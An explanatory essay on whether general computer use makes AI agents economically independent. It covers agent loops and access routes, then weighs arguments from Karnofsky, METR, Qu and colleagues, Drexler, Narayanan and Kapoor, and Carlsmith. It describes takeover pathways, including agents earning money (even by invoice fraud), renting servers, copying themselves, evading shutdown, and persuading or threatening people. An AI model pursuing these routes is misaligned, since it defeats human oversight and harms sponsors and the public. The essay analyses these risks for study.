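# General computer use as a threshold for AI acting independently in the economy

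## What general computer use is, and what it leaves out

General computer use is the ability of an AI system to carry out arbitrary tasks in ordinary software through the screen, keyboard and mouse interfaces built for people. A bookkeeper working from home uses the same interfaces to pay her employer's bills. An AI system that works this way is called a computer-use agent. It combines a large language model, which is a program trained on large amounts of text and, in this case, images, with ordinary software that sends the model pictures of the screen and carries out the clicks and keystrokes it specifies. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab, 2026) names Anthropic's Claude Cowork, OpenAI's Codex and the open-source OpenClaw among the systems that already take on such work.

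A general computer-use agent differs from the scripts companies have long used to replay a fixed sequence of clicks in one program. It has to follow a plain-language instruction in a program it has not encountered before. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test of this ability, with open-ended tasks in arbitrary applications.

### The loop

A computer-use agent works in a loop, which Bai, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient GUI Agents*, write in one line:

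aₜ ~ π(g, oₜ, mₜ)

Here g is the user's goal, oₜ is what the agent observes of the interface at step t, and mₜ is what it has kept from earlier steps. The model's policy π gives each possible action a probability, and aₜ is the action drawn from it. The action changes the state of the computer, the agent observes the result, and the cycle repeats. The goal g stays the same throughout and comes from outside the formula.

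Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, a guide for developers, describes how this works in practice. The developer sends the model a task and a set of 17 permitted operations, including taking a screenshot, zooming in on part of it, clicking, typing, scrolling and waiting. The model has no direct connection to the computer. It replies with a request, such as a left click 512 pixels from the left edge of the screen and 742 from the top, and the developer's program performs that click on a machine the developer provides. The program then sends the result back to the model, which makes its next request. The loop stops when the model answers in text without requesting another action, or when it reaches the developer's limit on the number of rounds.

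Suppose a small firm asks such an agent to pay an invoice that a supplier has emailed. The work might go like this:

1. The agent requests a screenshot and gets a picture of the firm's inbox. It clicks on the supplier's message, opens the attachment, and zooms in because the account number is in small print.
2. It opens the accounting program, finds the purchase order, compares the amounts, and searches for an earlier payment with the same invoice number.
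3. It opens the bank's website and logs in with a username and password that the firm has put in its instructions. It then sends several actions together: click on the amount field, type the figure, take a screenshot. If the click fails, the developer's program should skip the typing, since the figure would otherwise land in whatever field happened to be active.
4. Before the click that releases the money, the program may stop and ask a person to confirm. OpenAI, in its own guide to computer use, tells developers to keep users in control of purchases and other actions that are hard to reverse.
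5. The agent takes another screenshot, looks for the bank's confirmation, marks the invoice as paid in the accounting program and reports back. The loop ends.

Larger companies may divide the job among several agents. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) lists separate agents for reading an invoice, checking it against orders and contracts, spotting duplicates and making the payment.

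Clicking is no longer the hardest part of computer use. Anthropic warns that its model sometimes carries on without checking whether a step worked, and advises developers to ask for a screenshot and an explicit check after each one. XLANG Lab's test includes an expense claim that is similar to the invoice task but harder. The agent has to use an old reimbursement portal, find the right amount in messy receipts, and trace the order through email and bank records. A new email changes the claim halfway through, and only the user can resolve one remaining inconsistency. Across its tasks, XLANG Lab found agents that performed individual actions well but dropped stated constraints, missed information that arrived late, or guessed when they should have asked.

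Web pages and many desktop programs carry a description of their own structure, which some agents read as text instead of relying on a picture of the screen. In *SCUBA* (2025), a test built on the business software Salesforce, one such description is a numbered list in which item 2 is a search box and item 4 is a button labelled "Favorites list". An agent with this list can pick an element by its label, while an agent with only a screenshot has to work out where the element is on the screen, a step researchers call grounding, as *HealthAdminBench* (2026) explains for hospital paperwork. But according to Bai and colleagues, the raw structure of a web page can run to 800,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads), and it is often incomplete or doesn't match what the page displays.

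Grounding held the field back until recently. Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) recall in *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* that two years earlier, agents relied on numbered labels over the screen or on a separate model to find the right button. Now the same model that writes code and solves mathematics problems also writes the click coordinates as ordinary text.

### Screen, programming interface and command line

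Software can also call other software directly through an application programming interface (API), a set of commands that a program's makers publish for other programs to use. *API Agents vs. GUI Agents* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) compares this with working through the screen, using the example of booking a one-hour meeting in Google Calendar. An agent with access to the API makes one call, while an agent using the screen opens the page, finds the day, fills in the fields and clicks to save. The API is faster, and it does not break when a designer moves a button. It is also easier to secure, because the owner can set permissions for each command, whereas an agent using the screen may click on anything there.

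Despite those drawbacks, the screen is useful because it gives agents access to more services than APIs do. An API offers only the functions that its developers decided to expose, and Zhang and colleagues note that makers of mobile apps often restrict outside access to keep control of their own systems. But whatever a human customer needs has to be on the screen. Suppliers, tax offices and online shops must all let people use their services through a web page, whether or not anyone has written an API for them. *Large Language Model-Brained GUI Agents* (2024) calls screen operations a universal control interface because the same few actions work in every program without adaptation. For the same reason, Sager, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use*, recommend visual observation and low-level control for building agents that generalise.

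The same skill lets an agent operate all these programs, but the agent may not know what to do in each one. In *Computer Use*, yusu calls every website its own "micro-world". Some shops require a login before the address and payment, while others take payment first and create the account afterwards. The same kind of item is called an issue in one program, a ticket in another and a card in a third. Much of the other knowledge an agent needs is unwritten, such as who has to approve a given purchase. Skill at clicking probably transfers between programs much better than this kind of knowledge does, and an agent paying invoices needs both.

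A third way for an agent to use a computer is to type commands into a terminal, a text window that programmers and system administrators use. *Terminal Agents* (2026) describes how an agent can use one to inspect folders, edit files, install and run programs, read logs and operate remote machines. Feedback is clearer than on a screen, because a command returns a code indicating success or failure. But commands also tend to have larger effects and are harder to undo, according to *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026).

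Much of what looks like screen work doesn't need the screen. Epoch AI reviewed the OSWorld tasks and judged that about 15% need only a terminal, and that scripts can replace much of the clicking in roughly another 30%. *Towards Universal Digital Agents* (2026) tested this by giving the tasks to two coding agents without any special method for controlling the screen. They solved about half, or about 70% in an audited count.

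Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled comparison in *GUI vs. CLI*. They gave two kinds of agent the same 440 desktop tasks in 18 applications, with the same goals, starting states and checks. One kind could use only the screen, and the other could change things only through a fixed package of commands for each application. The best screen agent passed 59.1% of the tasks and the best command agent 48.2%, though the command agent took well under half the time. The package limited the command agents, since its commands could satisfy only 37.6% of the items checked. When the researchers added the missing commands, success rose to 69.3%. They treat that figure as an upper bound because they used the checks to identify which commands were missing. The result fits the argument about reach, since commands work very well where somebody has supplied them, but an agent can use the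 screen even where nobody has.

In practice, the routes are merging. For its GPT-6 Astra model, OpenAI recommends that developers let the model write short programs that move the mouse and press the keys, so that one request can cover many actions. yusu defines a computer-use agent broadly enough to include every channel a person could use, including commands and APIs. That definition seems sensible for economic questions, because a firm that wants its supplier paid does not care how the agent does it. The screen matters mainly in the part of the economy that offers no other means of access.

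### Four things that come apart

Besides skill with software, the bookkeeper has her employer's permission to work unattended, a bank account of her own, and aims, such as paying her rent, that predate the invoice and will outlast it. A person has all of these together, which may be why discussions of AI agents so often conflate them, but software can have some without the others.

Capability is what a system can do when it has the access and permission it needs. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) gives the example of an agent that does well on every test but must consult its user before each action. If that agent also works on borrowed accounts and stops when the task is done, it has capability but none of the other three.

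Autonomy means acting for long stretches without a person approving or correcting the steps. Feng and colleagues grade it by the user's role, which may be operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. In the invoice example, an approver presses the button that releases the money, while an observer sees afterwards that it was paid. An agent can have a lot of autonomy and few abilities. Their example is an agent that can use only a calculator but runs in the background all day with nobody watching.

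Researchers disagree about how much autonomy depends on capability. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision that developers can make either way for the same model, and they want tests to measure autonomy and capability separately. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) contrasts this view with an earlier scheme by Morris and co-authors, in which higher levels of autonomy come as capability grows, and notes that most evaluations of autonomy still rely on capability tests. Both views are partly right, because autonomy depends on permission as well as ability. A firm can refuse to let a very capable agent work alone, but an agent that loses track of its task after ten minutes can't do a week of unattended work even if it is allowed to.

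Control of resources is the power to decide what happens to money, accounts and computing time, without someone else being able to take them back. The invoice agent spends the firm's money but does not control it. It has a sponsor, the person or company that provides its accounts, money and computing power and can withdraw them. The firm can change the password in the agent's instructions at any time. A simple smart contract, a small program on a blockchain that holds digital currency and pays it out under fixed rules, can have control without the other capacities. If its developers kept no override, nobody can take the money back, but the contract cannot read an email, does nothing until somebody sends it a transaction, and has no goals.

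A persistent goal is an aim that keeps steering an agent's actions across tasks and sessions, even after the agent has carried out the original instruction. This is different from the ability to pursue a long, complicated task. An agent can work through an expense claim for 300 steps and have no aim left once it has filed the claim. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) describes agents along four dimensions, which *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (2026) summarises as autonomy, efficacy (the ability to act directly on an environment), goal complexity and generality. Goal complexity covers the ability to break an objective into parts and plan over a long time. The four dimensions don't include goal persistence or ownership of resources.

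In the basic loop, the user's request sets the goal, which lapses when the model stops requesting actions. Developers can carry a goal over by saving notes and giving them to the model next time, but then the developer is maintaining the goal. A tutoring chatbot that uses such notes to relate every lesson to an exam in June comes close to having a persistent goal. It lacks the other three properties, since it can only talk, speaks only when the pupil opens the app, and owns nothing. Its persistent goal is also a weak example, because the pupil asked for help with the exam and can call it off. A stronger example would be an invoice agent that kept trying to cut the firm's costs after paying the bill, although nobody had asked it to.

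Human-level computer use is a capability by definition. An agent that had it could, for example, pay an invoice as well as a bookkeeper can. The dispute over thresholds is about whether it would also give the agent autonomy, control of resources or persistent goals.

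## The case that general computer use is a threshold

Some writers on AI risk think that general computer use would bring the other capabilities within reach. An agent that could do whatever a person can do at a computer could also earn money, spend it, and arrange to keep running without depending on any particular company. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, gave an early version of the argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed version, about AI systems that pay for and extend their own operation. Neither work singles out computer use as the decisive skill, but together they contain every step of the argument.

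### From one skill to independence

Suppose the small firm's invoice agent becomes as good with a computer as the bookkeeper. The argument then goes as follows:

1. The agent can do any remote job. The browser that shows it the firm's bank account can also show it job boards and clients' emails.
2. It earns money. Karnofsky thinks such systems might have the skills of unusually well-paid workers, including software engineers and quantitative traders.
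3. It buys what it needs to run. Customers don't have to turn up in person to rent servers from Amazon Web Services, as Karnofsky points out. He adds that an agent could sign a contract digitally and pay by bank transfer or in cryptocurrency.
4. It runs more copies of itself. A bookkeeper with savings can't buy a second bookkeeper who already knows everything she knows, but an agent can rent another server and start one. The copy earns too, and its income helps to pay for the next.
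5. It hires people for tasks that need a body, such as collecting a parcel or plugging in a machine. Qu and colleagues give the example of RentaHuman, a platform where agents can already hire people for physical work.
6. It stops depending on any one sponsor. The firm can still change its passwords and close its accounts, but copies that run on other companies' servers and pay their own way carry on.

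The argument is strong because people open accounts, rent servers and post job advertisements on a screen, so an agent that can do any remote job already has the skills for the later steps. But skill isn't always enough, since many people who use computers well can't make a living online. The later steps also depend on other people. Clients have to pay, a bank or payment service has to accept the agent's business, and the cloud company has to let the copies keep running.

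However, an agent might make money before it has mastered general computer use. METR (2024), a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, studied how agents outside human control might multiply. It had expected them to struggle for revenue, but came to think that even fairly weak agents could earn a lot. Its example is business email fraud, in which a criminal might pose as a supplier and ask a firm to pay a false invoice. Agents with 5% of that market would take in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. If METR is right, an agent willing to commit fraud could cover its costs well before it reached human-level computer use. An agent that had to satisfy paying clients would need much more of the bookkeeper's skill.

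### Numbers instead of superintelligence

Earlier arguments that AI could overpower humanity usually assumed superintelligence, meaning abilities far beyond any person's. Karnofsky cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who imagined a system that could invent new weapons, break into software across the world and manipulate people at will. Karnofsky doesn't reject that argument, but he thinks AI could overpower humanity even without superintelligence.

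He instead assumes an AI system that has no body but can do anything a remote worker can do. He also assumes that training the system takes far more computing power than running it. He estimates that whoever trained it could then use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year. The copies could earn money to rent more hardware, and could research how to run more copies on the hardware they had. For comparison, he imagines a huge and growing population of skilled people on another planet who try to bring down human civilisation using only the internet. He thinks we would worry about them even if none of them was a genius.

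Holden Karnofsky said in an interview that the entire case for extreme concern works even if AI never becomes smarter than a human (Wiblin and Harris, 2023, *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over*). Some people doubt that extra intelligence brings much extra power, because they think the world is too unpredictable for even a brilliant plan to work reliably. They can still accept that a very large AI workforce matters.

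Computer use plays a different part in each of the two situations that Karnofsky considers. In the one he expects, companies run enormous numbers of AI systems because it is profitable. These systems don't have to earn the money for their first copies, which people have already paid for, but they lack a place to run that is safe from shutdown. Karnofsky suggests that they could persuade or threaten people into renting servers for them, or appear to work for a company while using its machines for something else.

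Karnofsky also considers a world where people deliberately run very few AI systems. A single agent might then break into some servers, make a few copies of itself, recruit a few people and start earning. To outsiders it might look like a group of people renting servers for a trading business. This is much closer to the six steps, but Karnofsky's concern here is with any AI that can find enough security holes to get free, which takes more specialised skill than office work. He also remarks that an agent could rent servers by posing as an ordinary customer, which suggests an easier way to start. General computer use is the critical skill only in that version.

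### Why Karnofsky sets motive aside

Karnofsky asks readers to suppose that, for some strange reason, people keep designing AI systems that work together to overthrow humanity. He then considers whether those systems would succeed, leaving out the question of why they would want to overpower anyone.

He does this partly because someone who thinks AI could never defeat humanity will probably find any discussion of its motives pointless. He also thinks that whether AI could defeat humanity affects who has the burden of proof. Very few things could end human civilisation if they tried, so if people are about to build one, he wants to hear why it would be safe before asking why it would be dangerous.

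That is a reasonable way to isolate the question of ability, but it assumes a lot, namely that the systems are hostile and that huge numbers of them cooperate. Karnofsky's conclusion is therefore conditional on these assumptions and doesn't cover how likely they are to be true.

An AI agent doesn't have to be hostile to become economically independent. An ordinary instruction from a person, such as to keep earning money, might be enough to make it start renting servers. METR makes a similar point in a March 2024 protocol for testing whether AI systems could cause serious harm on their own. The system doesn't have to escape or develop harmful goals by itself, because a person could steal it and tell it what to do. Qu and colleagues also assume that a developer, perhaps seeking profit or running an experiment, sets a goal such as long-term survival or steady revenue. In their analysis, the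 agent changes its methods but never rewrites that goal.

### Amodei's "powerful AI"

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, includes computer use in his definition of the AI that worries him. Fortune (2026) noted that he had been giving most of the essay's warnings for years, but that he now stated some of them more starkly and expected some of the dangers sooner.

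Powerful AI, as Amodei describes it, would have every interface available to a person working virtually, including text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard and internet access. It could use them to order materials, direct experiments and give people instructions. It could work on a task for weeks, as an employee would, and the computers used to train it could run millions of copies. It would have no body, but Amodei doesn't think this would limit it much, since people already do a lot for others they have never met.

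Amodei's definition requires much more than Karnofsky's. Powerful AI is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and uses all those interfaces better than the most capable people do. Computer use is only one of several requirements, so the definition doesn't support the claim that computer use is enough. He thinks a large population of such systems would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to, and that the key question is whether it would choose to.

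### A threshold for testers

*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023), from the group that later became METR, proposed a more specific danger threshold, autonomous replication and adaptation. An agent reaches it when it can acquire resources, copy itself, and adapt to new problems it meets in the real world. The agents tested in the paper were far from this threshold.

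They chose this combination because it affects how well anyone can put a limit on the risk. As long as an agent needs people to pay for its servers and restart it after a crash, those people limit how much harm it can do. If it can do both for itself, it can add computing power and improve its own tools after the tests are over. The test results are then a much weaker guide to what it might do later.

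Computer use is probably necessary but not sufficient for this. An agent that can't open an email account or rent a server can do little on its own. One that can do both may still fail when a website changes its checks against automated visitors, or when a competitor offers the same service for less. The bookkeeper would look for other work, which takes judgement as well as skill with software. This ability to adapt is part of the threshold, and the six steps mostly assume it.

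METR's 2024 protocol covers only systems that can carry out substantial general computer-use tasks on their own. METR expects the first dangerous autonomous systems to be fairly general, at least in tasks done at a computer. It says less capable systems can still be dangerous in other ways, for example by helping someone design a weapon, and that other tests should cover those dangers. So METR treats general computer use as the point where the risk from autonomous systems becomes worth measuring, which is a weaker claim than that the risk arrives all at once.

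### Four levels of independence

Qu and colleagues define a self-sovereign agent as a lasting AI system that gets and spends the resources it needs and acts through digital interfaces without continuing human involvement. It has four properties:

- Operational independence means that it carries out tasks without a person watching in real time.
- Resource autonomy means that it can get and spend enough money or computing time to keep going without a fixed human sponsor.
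- Persistence means that it can move or copy itself between computer systems, so that no single party can easily shut it down.
- Adaptive capability means that it can change its behaviour, strategies or tools as conditions change.

They describe the path to such an agent as a spectrum and divide it into four levels.

| Level | What the agent can do | What can still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Use software and carry out long tasks under supervision, with a sponsor's accounts and money | The sponsor ends the program or withdraws the passwords |
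| 2. Economically self-sustained | Hold and spend its own funds, and expect to earn at least what it costs to run | The hosting company shuts down the server or account it depends on |
| 3. Replication-persistent | Rent new servers, move its keys and memory to them, and resume work without help | Others remove copies faster than it can start new ones, or its way of earning stops working |
| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Test and install changes to its own strategies, tools and code | No single company or authority can do it alone |

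General computer use by itself reaches Level 1. Even if the invoice agent never made a mistake, it would still be at Level 1, because the firm would still be its sponsor. It might not have operational independence, since Level 1 only requires long tasks under supervision.

Supporters of the threshold view can reply that a capable agent could take the next step itself. Qu and colleagues point out that whoever holds a cryptocurrency wallet's digital keys controls it, and that the wallet doesn't need to be in a verified person's name. They also describe cloud services that accept cryptocurrency. On this view, an agent at Level 1 could get control of some money with skills it already has.

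That reply works better for some steps than for others. Setting up a wallet and moving files to a new server take skill with a computer, but making a profit also depends on what customers will pay and what competitors charge. Level 4 requires a different ability, self-improvement. Qu and colleagues say that agents' attempts to improve themselves can damage abilities they already had, and that nobody has solved this problem. They think self-sovereign agents are possible in the near term because most of the parts exist, but they acknowledge that there is little evidence of agents supporting themselves for long in realistic conditions.

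### Whether the change would be sudden

The best argument for a sudden change is that the last missing skill makes all the others useful. A model may be able to write a contract, build a website and keep accounts, but if it can't complete one registration form, a person has to do it. That person slows the whole business down and has a chance to notice that something is wrong. METR worries about autonomous systems that can complete harmful tasks without people being the bottleneck. Once the model can complete the last form itself, it and all its copies can work at their own speed.

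Agents' behaviour could also change faster than their abilities do. Karnofsky compares a possible AI takeover to civil wars and revolutions, in which people quickly start fighting once they see a chance to act together and win. Agents waiting for such a chance might give little warning. But they would already need a shared aim, which Karnofsky assumes for the sake of argument.

The idea of a "last missing skill" may not describe real agents very well. The lapses that XLANG Lab found, such as dropped constraints, happen some of the time, on some tasks. Qu and colleagues note that agents build on their own earlier output, so a small mistake near the start can spoil everything after it. This kind of reliability tends to improve gradually. Even Amodei, who defines powerful AI by a list of requirements, describes the growth of AI's cognitive abilities as smooth.

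METR's protocol uses a continuous measure for similar reasons. METR wanted to be able to forecast progress and to say how far a system was from needing stronger precautions, and a single pass or fail can't do that. It sorts tasks into seven levels by how long they take a person, from a few minutes at level 0 to between 64 and 256 hours at level 6. It averages the agent's success rate within each level and adds up the seven averages to get a total, L. It then converts this total into a time horizon in hours:

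H = 4ᴸ / 60

In one of METR's hypothetical examples, an agent completes half the tasks that take a person a few hours and a tenth of those that take about a day, and its horizon is 1.7 hours. In another, an agent completes 85% of the few-hour tasks and 70% of the day-long ones, and its horizon is 8.2 hours. An agent could pass through every value in between, and the formula sets no point at which it becomes independent.

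METR still set a limit on this scale because companies have to decide when to act. It judged that a system with a horizon below one hour was unlikely to pose a substantial risk of catastrophe, defined as more than 0.1%, and called this limit very conservative. METR was describing where it felt confident in March 2024 and did not claim that anything changes suddenly at one hour. Its later work on rogue agents also seems to have given lower priority to a specific threshold for replication and more to measuring general autonomy and adaptation, according to PulseAugur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, which is a machine-written summary and so a weak source.

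Gradual progress in each step can still produce a fairly sudden change in the whole. METR notes that an agent has to do many routine tasks reliably to build up resources and become hard to shut down. If it succeeds at each only 10% of the time, it has almost no chance of completing dozens in a row. Suppose a job has 30 steps, each step succeeds or fails independently, and one failure ruins the job. The chance of finishing is then the success rate for one step raised to the power of 30:

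| Success rate for each step | Chance of completing all 30 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 4% |
| 95% | 21% |
| 99% | 74% |
| 99.9% | 97% |

As its success rate on single steps rises from 90% to 99%, the agent goes from nearly always failing at whole jobs to usually completing them. Real agents can notice some mistakes and try again, so the actual figures would differ and the rise would probably be less steep. Still, this seems the most plausible sense in which computer use could be a threshold, since steady progress on single steps might make an agent useful for whole jobs within a short time.

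Copying might produce a sharper change. Qu and colleagues say that a line of agents survives when it starts new copies faster than others shut them down. If both rates stay the same for each running copy, the number of copies, N, changes as follows:

dN/dt = (λ_spawn − λ_takedown) × N

Here λ_spawn is the rate at which each copy starts new ones, and λ_takedown is the rate at which others remove them. The population grows exponentially if copying is faster than removal and dies out if it is slower, so a small improvement in skill could turn decline into growth. The rogue-replication timeline for *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario published on the AI Alignment Forum, describes rapid growth of this kind. In it, the first agents appear in mid-2026, after a developer openly releases a capable model, and there are about 100,000 by November. The scenario is a forecast, so it isn't evidence that such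 growth would happen.

The equation also allows for a much slower start. If agents start 12 new copies a week for every 100 already running, and others shut down 11, the population takes about 70 weeks to double. Cloud companies, banks and police would have time to respond. If they raised shutdowns to 13 a week for every 100 running, the population would begin to shrink, even though the agents would be just as good at using computers as before.

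## The case that capability changes little without autonomy and persistent goals

Even if the firm's agent paid every invoice perfectly, it would still be at the first of Qu and colleagues' four levels, using the firm's accounts and stopping when the task was done. Several writers expect capable AI mostly to stay at that level. They may accept that AI will become very good at people's jobs, but they think skill doesn't give an agent permission to act alone or a goal of its own, and that people will continue to decide whether it gets either.

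### Capable AI as a set of services

K. Eric Drexler, in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), objects to picturing advanced AI as a mind that pursues its own aims. Most AI that companies sell provides a service, such as translating text or recognising speech. Drexler thinks this could continue however capable AI becomes, and calls the result comprehensive AI services. In his model, no single agent has to be able to do everything. The services are general as a collection, and one of them is developing new services. If the small firm needed to match invoices in two currencies and no existing service could do it, a development service would build and test one that could. Such technology can also produce agents, but Drexler said in a 2018 EA Global talk, also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, that they are not central to it.

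Drexler's main example is translation. Broad knowledge of psychology, history, chemistry and engineering might improve a system's translations, so the best system might have far more knowledge than any person. But each job starts with a text and ends with its translation. If developers train the system for quality and efficiency, the training does not reward using computing power for anything else. Drexler concludes that broad knowledge of the world need not lead to strategic behaviour.

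He also separates learning from competence. A bookkeeper learns while she works, so ten years of handling the firm's money might change what she wants to do with it. But developers can stop training a model and release a version that stays the same however many invoices it pays.

Drexler thinks the incentives to build the dangerous kind of agent, one that keeps transforming itself, are "remarkably small", because anyone able to build it could more easily use the same technology to build services that do the same work. He accepts that competition will push companies and armies to let AI make quick tactical decisions. But he thinks strategic decisions are different because the stakes are higher, speed matters less, and people can evaluate the AI's advice before acting on it.

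The technology has not developed quite as Drexler imagined. One language model can now write code, solve mathematics problems and click buttons, which looks more like a single general worker than a catalogue of specialised services. Drexler wrote four years later, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, that language models had diverged far from anything he anticipated, but that his abstract model still fitted reality quite well. That is a fair defence, because his argument only requires the task to be limited, and a general model that pays one invoice and stops is still providing a service.

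The argument is weaker for jobs with no natural end. Unlike "pay this invoice", an instruction such as "keep our costs down" could occupy an agent for years. Drexler agrees that people will want AI systems that plan and act in the world, and that some of these might tend to acquire resources and preserve themselves. But he may underestimate the demand for them. Someone who just wants more money might pay a lot for an agent that earns it unsupervised, which a catalogue of separate services doesn't offer.

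### Labour that someone buys

The economic version of the argument treats an agent that works only on instruction as a kind of labour. A simple formula shows what better computer use would change for the firm:

profit = p × F(L + qN) − wL − cN

L is the number of hours of human work the firm buys, and N is the number of hours of agent work. F gives the output from those hours, and p is the price of that output. The hourly wage is w, an hour of the agent's time costs c, and q is how much of a bookkeeper's hourly work the agent does in an hour. The agent becomes cheaper once c/q falls below w.

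Suppose the bookkeeper costs £20 an hour and the agent £2 (both figures are invented). If q is 0.05, replacing an hour of her work with the agent's costs £40, so the firm keeps her on the job. If q rises to 0.5, the replacement costs £4, and the firm will probably give the agent most of the invoices. Better computer use could therefore change output, profits and employment suddenly. But only q has changed, and the owner still chooses L and N, and the formula still measures the owner's profit.

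*Much Ado About Autonomy*, a post on a little-known blog, explains why a firm might prefer to keep its agents' autonomy limited. Companies already delegate work by giving people defined jobs and holding them responsible, and an agent with a boss and a limited role fits this arrangement. The post predicts that businesses with customers and legal duties will refuse full autonomy to agents that could go rogue.

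However, the formula leaves out the cost of supervision. If someone has to spend 15 minutes checking each hour of the agent's work, that costs £5, more than twice as much as the agent. The owner can save more by dropping the checks than by finding a cheaper agent, and dropping them will seem safer as the agent gets better. Drexler's distinction between tactics and strategy doesn't help much here, because paying invoices is the kind of routine decision he would expect a firm to hand over.

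Strategic decisions might pass to AI more slowly. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses what would be left for human brains to do if AI took over most of the decisions of a chief executive such as Apple's Tim Cook. An owner who always accepts the AI's recommendation keeps little beyond formal authority and the choice to switch providers. She loses that choice too if the agent escapes its sponsor's control. So the economic argument is right that buying more capable labour doesn't by itself remove the buyer, but it doesn't show that the buyer will keep making the decisions.

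### Capability and power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish what an AI system can do from the power it has to change things in the world. The invoice agent may be skilled enough to empty the firm's bank account, but it has the power to do so only if someone gives it the password and a high enough payment limit. The firm decides whether to grant that access when it deploys the agent, whatever the model's developer did earlier.

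Control therefore depends largely on how the firm deploys the agent. The firm can give the agent only the permissions it needs, cap each payment, keep a log for an auditor, and have the bank freeze the account if it sees unusual activity. Engineers use similar methods for other systems that might fail. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to try an AI system on less important work before trusting it with consequential decisions. An agent that took an instruction to cut costs so literally that it stopped paying suppliers would probably do so while it was still handling small bills.

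*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, restated the argument that people can control AI without first solving alignment, the problem of making an AI system's aims match what people want, and that this doesn't seem particularly hard. Many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. For example, an agent with a payment limit would still have the same limit if it became twice as capable. The guide suggested that the field wasn't close to AI that repeatedly improves itself, but acknowledged that its whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if someone built such AI.

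They also reject the idea of a threshold. Their May 2025 essay *AGI is not a milestone* is about artificial general intelligence, a loose term for AI that can do most of what people can do. It argues that no level of capability will lead to sudden effects, partly because economic effects depend on diffusion, which takes decades. Companies have to turn models into products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations or laws may have to change. The guide illustrates the gap between access and use with ChatGPT. Almost a year after it first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day.

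That figure covers chatbot users in 2025, so it is weak evidence about firms that use agents now. Slow adoption also matters less to the threshold argument than to forecasts of economic growth. Even if most accountants took twenty years to trust an agent with the bank account, one person could give an agent some money before then and tell it to earn more. But Narayanan and Kapoor's case for safety doesn't depend on slow adoption. They say their economic and safety arguments overlap very little, and that a reader can accept one without the other.

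Some capabilities are ways of getting power, which is a serious weakness in the separation between the two. An agent that is good at breaking into computers may not need to be given the password, and one that is good at persuasion may talk the owner into raising its payment limit. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. If that prediction is wrong, some of the limits outside the system are much weaker than they look. *AI is Not Normal Technology* disputes their view that control needs no technical breakthroughs, and objects that they move too quickly from the claim that AI's effects will arrive gradually to the claim that AI resembles earlier technologies.

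In February 2026, they announced a paper on measuring agents' reliability, which they described as being about the gap between capability and reliability. That gap matters to a firm deciding whether to let an agent handle its money unsupervised, because an agent that can pay any invoice may still pay the wrong one once a week. They had said earlier that they wanted to develop their leaderboard for AI agents into an early warning system that would identify when agents reach the capabilities needed for transformative effects. They therefore accept a kind of threshold, though they think crossing it is not always enough to produce those effects.

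In May 2026, they published a policy essay opposing extraordinary government intervention through the Knight Institute, a free-speech institute at Columbia University. The Berkman Klein Center summarised it in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). Stephen Downes, an education researcher who doesn't really agree with them, lists their reasons. Such measures tend to restrict activity because of harms that people expect but haven't yet seen, limit the freedom of people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, and bypass normal government processes. Their alternative is resilience, meaning many smaller changes that help society cope when something goes wrong. This follows from the view that danger arises in deployment. A limit on how capable models may become would make more sense if a capable agent could overcome the other controls by itself.

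### A chain of conditions

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes the danger more seriously, but his analysis also shows how much has to happen after AI becomes capable. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, his 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, divides the risk into six conditions. They concern AI systems that outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, business strategy or hacking; that make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives; and that understand what they would gain by having power over people.

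Carlsmith estimated the probability that each condition would hold by 2070, assuming that all the earlier ones did:

| Condition | Carlsmith's estimate in 2021 |
|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% |
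| Some systems in use do seek power in unintended ways, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six figures gives about 5%. Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10% in 2022.

If people were certain to be able to build such systems, the first figure would rise from 65% to 100% and the total from about 5% to 8%. This increase is significant, but far smaller than someone might expect on learning that extremely capable AI was definitely coming. General computer use wouldn't guarantee the first condition, because an agent could operate every program as well as a bookkeeper without outperforming the best people in science or hacking. Carlsmith's definition also requires planning and an understanding of power.

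The usual reason to expect AI systems to seek power is instrumental convergence, the idea that money, power and survival are useful for almost any goal. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad examines attempts to prove this idea mathematically, and argues that the leading theorems don't establish that AI agents are likely to seek power in a way that threatens humanity.

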